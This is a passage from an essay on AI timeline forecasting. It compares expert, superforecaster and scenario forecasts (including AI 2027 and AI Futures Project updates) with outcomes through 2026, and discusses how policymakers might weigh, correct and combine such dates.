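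The panel also predicted when the horizon would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date fits poorly with their median forecast for December. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. For it to take until the end of 2030, each doubling after 2026 would have to take more than three years.

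Some experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or expected METR to run out of tasks long enough for a reliable measurement. Others may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The medians alone don't show which explanation is right. Extending the forecasters' own short-range growth rate, however, would have given a date about three years earlier.

### A median of 2050 for AGI

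In the same survey, panel members forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster date was 2047.

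These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that a median probability of 80%. A 50% chance overall requires 62.5% on the conditional curve, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches that level in about 2057. This calculation is rough, since it combines medians that may come from different people, but a reader who took 2050 as the unconditional date would be several years too early.

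The definition also leaves out physical work, so the forecast is not comparable with AI Impacts' dates for HLMI. AGI counts as having arrived only when a majority of the panel agrees that it exists, so the forecast is partly about how the panel will judge AI, as in the earlier dispute over rapid progress.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an earlier survey in which the superforecasters' median for AGI was 2081. Different definitions may explain part of the difference between 2081 and 2047, but it is too large to ignore. Participants in the persuasion tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

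According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If half the variance is individual, a typical expert's range is about 70% (the square root of one half) as wide as the whole panel's. Someone who consults a single expert will usually hear a range too narrow to cover the field's disagreement.

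### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

People who expected much faster progress than the panel did were more accurate about 2025. At the start of that year, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
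|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

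SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, is the clearest case of an AI capability that arrived later than forecast. Some forecasters argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores this high usually climb quickly. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound, and it cannot fully explain why the best model stopped at about 81%. Faulty questions probably did not cause this, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

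The accurate FrontierMath median deserves less credit than it seems to, because some people answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which gave them a much better starting point. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates them from people who answered before the announcement. The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date at the end of 2024.

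The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But when Epoch AI started from $6.4 billion and tripled it, the high end of the growth many respondents expected, it still got only $19.2 billion. Revenue had actually grown almost fivefold. As in Cotra's model, the wrong growth rate caused more of the error than the wrong starting level.

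Forecasters also underestimated how much models could help people make biological weapons. They put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but the high rating also covered meaningful help for a person with only basic training. Epoch AI compares this with another 2025 study, which found that superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated such help. OpenAI was judging its own model, though, so its rating is weaker evidence about real novices than a laboratory trial would be.

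### AI 2027 against events

Readers can check a detailed scenario by comparing the pace of events with its schedule. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described AI systems that automate coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, the lead forecaster, had worked at OpenAI. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but not the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, that the others' medians were later, and that readers might treat the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible outcomes. The team therefore expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario.

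In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at roughly 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it places twelve months away would take sixteen months.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine their measures. The February estimate averaged categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which the graders did not want to dominate the result. The components also disagreed widely:

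- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the scenario's pace or 0.66 times, depending on whether the graders used a corrected curve or one published earlier with an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

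A critic writing in Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65%, while AI's effect on programmers' productivity was at only 17% of the prediction. Productivity matters more to the scenario than test scores because faster research is supposed to drive everything that follows. One of the forecasters replied that revenue, another sign of practical usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. The forecasters attribute much of the productivity shortfall to overestimating the starting level in early 2025.

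The scenario's political predictions did worse. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects by mid-2026. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this had not happened, and the largest measured error was in the prediction about public attention to AI.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

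His examples include the two benchmarks above and revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. The usual forecast was that 4% of work tasks would be done with AI's help at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

The timing of the comparison makes underestimates easier to find. A record benchmark score can only rise, so in October 2026 a forecast for December may already be too low, but nobody can yet show that it is too high. The one forecast Todd thought might be too optimistic, his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026, was still unresolved when he wrote. This censoring problem affects the tally of errors, but a forecast of 32% is still too low when the score is already 94%.

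Todd's choice of questions also favours fields where AI improved quickly, especially mathematics. The tournament and the AI Digest survey provide a check on this, because their organisers chose the questions before the outcomes were known. All four AI results in the tournament beat expectations. Among the AI Digest's five benchmarks, progress clearly beat the forecast on Cybench and OSWorld, fell short on SWE-bench Verified and roughly matched it on the other two. Todd's conclusion therefore holds for most experts and generalists, but less well for people who already expected very fast progress. Experts also don't always rank above superforecasters, since in spring 2026 superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

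Whether company leaders were only slightly wrong depends on how the error is measured. An event promised in six months that takes eighteen is a year late, which is small compared with errors of decades. But it takes three times the predicted lead time, which would be a clear failure under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favourable to prominent forecasters. Of five settled predictions, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site deliberately chooses the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is not representative of forecasts in general. It still shows that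 some leaders' dates were too early, while most researchers' forecasts were too late.

Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and there have been none. Predicting little change is an easy way to be right over a short period, as the tournament's simple rules showed, but these forecasters also avoided assuming that a jump in test scores would quickly change the whole economy. Revenue did not fit the pattern of fast progress in capabilities and slow adoption, because customers spent more than even the AI Digest's optimists had expected.

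### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

So far, people who expect AGI early have not been consistently better than others at forecasting AI a year ahead. If they had been, that would be a reason to trust their dates. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

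Epoch AI explains why forecasters can be right about near-term progress but wrong about long-term dates. Two people may both expect a benchmark score to double next year, but one sees that as a large step towards automating all work, while the other thinks the benchmark measures something narrow. They agree on the growth rate but not on the threshold for automating all work, and checking the score can test only the growth rate.

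The persuasion tournament produced a similar result for risk. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with any of their estimates of the chance of catastrophes by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, because those estimates did not concern when AGI would arrive. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead.

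### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project updates its dates several times a year, so readers can see how stable they are. Between summer 2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. The project's dates moved later again during 2025, but in 2026 they moved earlier.

The table tracks one milestone, an automated coder good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland is another of the project's forecasters.

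| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the change. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. A new Anthropic model had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. There was much less to measure for this threshold than for the doubling time.

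The forecasters gave wide ranges with their medians. In August, Kokotajlo's middle 80% ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, a span of 43 years, so a change of several months in Lifland's median is small by comparison.

The forecast dates changed again on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. With such AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that this milestone would be reached before 2029.

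The main new evidence was METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

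Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's effect on the speed of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

The 1.7 figure is much less certain than it looks. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult the test questions were assumed to be. If AI still accounts for 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would make progress between 1.08 and 2.5 times as fast. The 80% was a subjective guess, and METR removed from the public report the specific evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration.

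The project's other methods also give different dates. Its model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure. Extrapolating from the time savings that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028. Employees may overstate those savings, while the extrapolation ignores any further acceleration as AI takes over more research.

Other forecasters changed their dates at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. Many others remain sceptical. Mowshowitz describes these revisions as responses to the METR report, so the forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than several independent studies would be.

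A careful forecaster should revise dates in response to new evidence, making them sometimes later and sometimes earlier, as happened here. Revisions that always went in the same direction would suggest a bias that the forecaster could have corrected. But the size of the revisions limits how precise the dates can be. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by about two years between the start of 2026 and August, so at least one of his medians must be wrong by about a year or more, whenever the automated coder arrives.

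Some of the changes in forecast dates come from further thought rather than new events. One forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April update gave one set of views on the dates, then corrected it after looking more closely at the numbers. The forecaster added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

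## How much weight to give an expert's date

Someone who has to act on a forecast can't wait for the forecasters' views to settle. A science minister who hears that the median expert expects AGI in 2050 can plan for that year, plan for an earlier or later one, or ignore the date and prepare for any year, and each choice has its defenders.

### Discount the date, shift it or keep it

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen treats expert dates as almost useless to anyone who can place only one bet. He thinks funders should back many ideas at once, gradually move money towards the ones that work, and keep returning to old failures in case conditions have changed. Videophones, for instance, flopped after the 1964 New York World's Fair and became a stock example of a product nobody wanted, but in 2012 he watched his aunt use an iPhone to video chat with her daughter.

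The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view of AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He argues that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years, because well-informed people disagree so much. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for early dates, gave a median of 2030 in the forecast Ord cites, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord suspects that a policymaker who heard only "four years" would take it to mean three to five. His argument would be weaker if one camp had a clearly better record, but so far neither the people who expect AGI early nor those who expect it late have been more accurate in the short run.

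Others would move expert dates earlier because AI has outpaced the researchers who study it. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison makes the fullest case that those researchers underestimated it. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complained that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

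AI Impacts gave the opposite advice in 2015, when it judged that predictions of human-level AI were probably too early by "roughly decades". It based this on suspected selection effects because it had no scored forecasts. The milestone forecasts it collected a year later turned out to be too early about as often as too late.

The same page also supports leaving the pooled date unchanged, since AI Impacts thought the forecasts might still be "quite informative" when taken together. Katja Grace's defence of its surveys also supports this.

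RAND, an American research organisation, compared surveys, prediction markets, computing models and trend extrapolation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. It rates the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, meaning that several methods agree on it, and any specific year as a weak one. This agreement doesn't show that the methods are accurate. RAND also finds no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI researchers' expertise in the field against superforecasters' expertise in forecasting.

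RAND's review also has weaknesses. Language models drafted most of the text, and four researchers directed, checked and revised their work. The review repeats a finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, although AI Impacts had warned in 2015 that errors in the analysis behind it put the finding in doubt.

### Noise is not bias

The unreliability of expert dates is not in itself a reason to expect AI later or sooner than experts predict, though people often treat it as one. The actual wait equals the predicted wait multiplied by an error factor R. If R is as likely to be above 1 as below it, the predicted wait is still the best median, however widely R varies. The median should move only if there is evidence that R is usually above 1 or usually below it.

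Suppose a panel expects a wait of 24 years and thinks there is an even chance that it will fall between 12 and 48. An analyst then finds a source of error that the panel overlooked. Half the time, it changes the wait by a factor of two or more, lengthening it as often as shortening it. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median stays at 24 years, but the middle half of the forecast widens to between 9 and 64. The chances of a wait under 12 years and of one over 48 years each rise from 25% to 32%.

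The average does rise, from 41 years to 69, because a wait can grow without limit but can't fall below zero. Anyone who summarises forecasts by their average will therefore think noise delays the event, even though it still has an even chance of arriving within 24 years.

An unreliable forecast deserves less weight when another source is available. If a trend model that is just as reliable gives a wait of 8 years, a reasonable compromise with the panel's 24 years is about 14. If the model gives 60 years, the compromise is about 38. The noise in the panel's forecast affects how far to move from it, but whether to move up or down depends on the other source.

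Ord warns against using uncertainty to justify choosing a convenient date. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also think it might not.

Of the 90 predictions about cultured meat whose dates had passed, 80 were too early, which is closer to evidence of bias. That is a reason to distrust the next company's launch date, but not an anonymous survey about AI.

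### Correcting the panel's date for AGI

The best way to see how fragile a correction can be is to try one. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AGI a median date of 2050 and quartiles of 2039 and 2065, so the predicted waits were 13, 24 and 39 years. (All three assume that AGI arrives before 2100.)

For earlier AI forecasts, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait gives a ratio to apply to these figures. A ratio below 1 means the event came sooner than expected.

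| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem (2025) | 12 years | 1 year | 0.08 |
| AI proves publishable theorems (2016) | 50 years | 10 years | 0.2 |
| AI writes a high-school history essay (2016) | 7 years | 7 years | 1.0 |
| AI sorts very long lists (2016) | 5 years | 6 years | 1.2 |
| AI scores 88% on SWE-bench Verified (2025) | 1 year | about 1.8 years | 1.8 |

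The first row comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median probabilities reach 50% in about 2037. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution to September 2026. The next three rows use AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

The last actual wait is an estimate, because the score had not reached the forecast level by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on this test of software repair rose from 71.7% just before 2025 to 80.9% at the end of it. Forecasters expected a rise of 16.3 points, and the actual rise was 9.2. At that pace, the full rise would take 1.8 years.

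The median ratio is 1.0, which leaves the panel's forecast unchanged. The geometric average, in which a doubled wait and a halved wait cancel out, is 0.51. Without the two mathematics forecasts, that average rises to 1.3.

| Correction | 25% likely by | 50% likely by | 75% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio (1.0) | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Geometric average of all five (0.51) | 2033 | 2038 | 2046 |
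| Geometric average without mathematics (1.3) | 2043 | 2057 | 2076 |

The same few forecasts can therefore support an earlier date, a later date or no change. Adding a single forecast can also move the averaged date by several years. Yudkowsky's example of a nine-year prediction that came true in a week has a ratio of about 0.002, and including it moves the date from 2038 to 2031. Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years has a ratio of at least 3, and including that instead moves the date to 2043.

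Five forecasts are far too few to estimate the average ratio. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 0.1 to 2.6, which puts the corrected median anywhere between 2028 and 2089. With ratios this scattered, estimating the average to within a quarter would take about 130 independent forecasts. These five are not independent, because three come from the same survey and both mathematical results relied on the same advances in AI reasoning.

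Censoring also pushes some ratios down. By 2026, a fifty-year forecast made in 2016 could not have had a final ratio above 0.2, and the Millennium forecast could not have had one much above 0.1.

All five events are also much narrower than AGI. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that AI improved so quickly at mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, so a model can practise by trial and error. An AI learning to run a profitable café that way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that making AI better at making AI is also testable, and could speed up everything else. The forecasting errors about mathematics are a warning about the date of AGI if Yudkowsky is right, but much weaker evidence about most office work if Ord is.

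The ratio method looks even worse under the "moving horizon" theory described in RAND's review, which holds that forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The review notes that the data are limited, but the panel's estimate of 24 years fits the theory. However, Müller and Bostrom report that an earlier poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also had a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, at least ten years before the panel gave the same year for AGI. If the theory were right, the panel should have given a later date than the earlier poll. The polls asked different people about different definitions, so comparing them can't show whether the theory is right.

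There are better reasons than these ratios to move the panel's median earlier. The members' own forecasts implied that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks about three years before the date they gave for it, and by May AI had almost reached the level they expected it to reach in December. They also answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Pointing out the inconsistency and asking them again would be more informative than multiplying their old answers by a number.

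### What to ask instead of a year

Nobody can check a predicted year until it comes, but the reasons for it are often easier to test. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. According to RAND's review, he thinks language models can't reach that level because they lack a model of the world, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. If language models become reliable planners by 2028, his date will lose much of its support before it arrives.

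An expert can also predict which of two things will come first, such as an AI that designs useful experiments or one that runs a small business for a year. The order could stay the same even if everything happens twice as fast as expected. Experts haven't predicted order well so far, since the order in the 2022 survey barely matched the actual one. But an interviewer can use the answers to see which obstacle an expert considers hardest, and can score the answers as soon as the first event happens.

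Conditional dates separate what the expert knows from what depends on other people. For example, a chip specialist might expect AGI in 2034 if spending on computing keeps growing and in 2055 if it stalls. Someone who asked only for a year might hear 2042, which matches neither case and doesn't help them decide what to do when spending falls. RAND recommends asking conditional questions because a government that knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether its own actions would change that chance.

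It must also be clear whether the question is about feasibility, deployment or the wider effect on society. In RAND's example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Early signs are useful if the expert names them in advance. An interviewer might ask what AI should be able to do by the end of 2027 if the predicted date is right, and what result would move that date by five years. RAND suggests reassessing plans that assume a distant date once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. It warns against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, because people dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional examinations without a dramatic change in policy.

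The last thing to request is a set of forecasts for the next 6 to 24 months, the range RAND proposes for regular tournaments. Scoring them gives experts feedback they can't yet get on a date in 2050. RAND describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

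The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find the panel members who did best on benchmark questions and see what they believe about other topics. This could help with forecasts a few years ahead but may not help with more distant ones, because short-run accuracy in the institute's earlier tournament was almost unrelated to views about long-term risks.

Fixed questions can miss what an expert considers most important. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* suggested ending each survey with an optional prompt for further thoughts. The panel already asks members to explain individual answers, but a member who thinks all the questions overlook the main obstacle needs somewhere to say so.

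### Combining experts, trends and generalists

Experts can name the quantity that matters, estimate the threshold it must reach and list the steps that a trend line leaves out. A trend model can then estimate the speed of change, where Fye and colleagues found quantitative methods strongest. Generalist forecasters can compare the result with how long similar changes took and assign it a probability. The method for forecasting geothermal costs already divides the work between specialists and a model in this way.

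There is good evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy on short-run questions. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast clearly beat typical individuals but did not clearly beat an extension of the past trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found weak evidence that the median beat a rule predicting no change. The published results don't show whether a mixture of the median and the trend would have done better than either.

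Research on pooling forecasts suggests that giving more weight to people with good records can also improve accuracy substantially. RAND's review cites a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, which identified forecasters who did much better than simple baselines. Most of the relevant records are for questions about the next year or two, and nobody knows whether weights based on them still work for events decades away.

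Combining helps less when the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose there are n equally accurate forecasts, each with a typical error s, and the correlation between any two errors is r. The typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each forecast's error has a standard deviation of s, averaging three forecasts with independent errors reduces it to 0.58s. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 0.93s, which is hardly better than using one forecast.

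RAND treats the shift towards earlier AGI dates as stronger evidence because it appears in several independent methods. But experts, Metaculus users and modellers watch the same AI releases and read each other's forecasts, so their errors are probably correlated. RAND also counts the investment of more than $300 billion a year by large technology companies as an indirect forecast, while conceding that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions. Agreement among these sources is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests.

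Forecasts also have to be about the same event before anyone averages them, and it is easy to confuse their definitions. In one passage, RAND describes the 2023 survey's "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom and sets a much lower bar than the survey's own.

Once the experts' definitions match, averaging their probabilities is safer than averaging their years. Ord thinks that mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil in this way would give a reasonable forecast, because the mixture covers both early and late dates.

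### Preparing too early or too late

People often argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because being caught unprepared would be worse than spending money too soon. RAND's review also gives the case against this. Money spent on a distant danger isn't available for present ones, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Such rules can also discourage people from attempting inventions, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody can count it.

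A small calculation shows when the date matters. Suppose that a government is considering a team to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, at a cost of $10 million a year. If it starts now, the team will be ready in January 2029. If it waits four years, the team will be ready in January 2033. Starting now costs an extra $40 million, and it pays off only if powerful AI arrives between those two dates. If p is the chance of that and L is the loss that the team would prevent, the government should start now when

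p × L > $40 million

The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it never arrives this century. Spread evenly, that is about 6% for the four years of the next presidential term. In Forethought's essay, Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years and a median of 2038, which works out at roughly 17% for the same term. Kokotajlo's distribution in that essay gives 35%.

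| Forecast | Median | Chance of arrival, 2029–2033 | Start now if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2050 | 6% | $650 million |
| Ord | 2038 | 17% | $240 million |
| Kokotajlo | 2030 | 35% | $110 million |

The three forecasts define advanced AI differently, so the comparison is rough. But under any of them, the government should start now if the team would prevent a loss of $1 billion, and wait if it would prevent a loss of only $50 million. The twenty-year disagreement about the median affects the decision only for losses between those amounts.

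The calculation can also justify too much preparation. If the imagined catastrophe is large enough, even a tiny chance of it would justify almost any expense, so the estimated loss needs as much scrutiny as the date. The team might also prepare for the wrong kind of AI, and a 50% chance of that would double all three thresholds.

A cheaper option is to shorten the time that preparation takes. A core staff that could expand within six months would cost $2 million a year, or $8 million over the four years instead of $40 million. It would protect the government almost as well if there were six months' warning, but not at all if there were none. RAND similarly argues that a government can wait for signs of unemployment before paying out more in benefits, but may need years to build the system that pays them.

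Planning only for early dates can also mean giving up valuable long-term projects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord considers a project that needs five years to produce results, such as founding a research field. The chance that AI arrives first might remove 20% or even 50% of its expected value. If the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one, it is still worth five times as much after losing half its value. He would therefore have different people prepare for different dates, instead of asking everyone to hedge against all of them.

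One commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, but that work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. The testing team is an example of the first kind, because it would still have something to test in 2040. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would not help if AI arrived in three.
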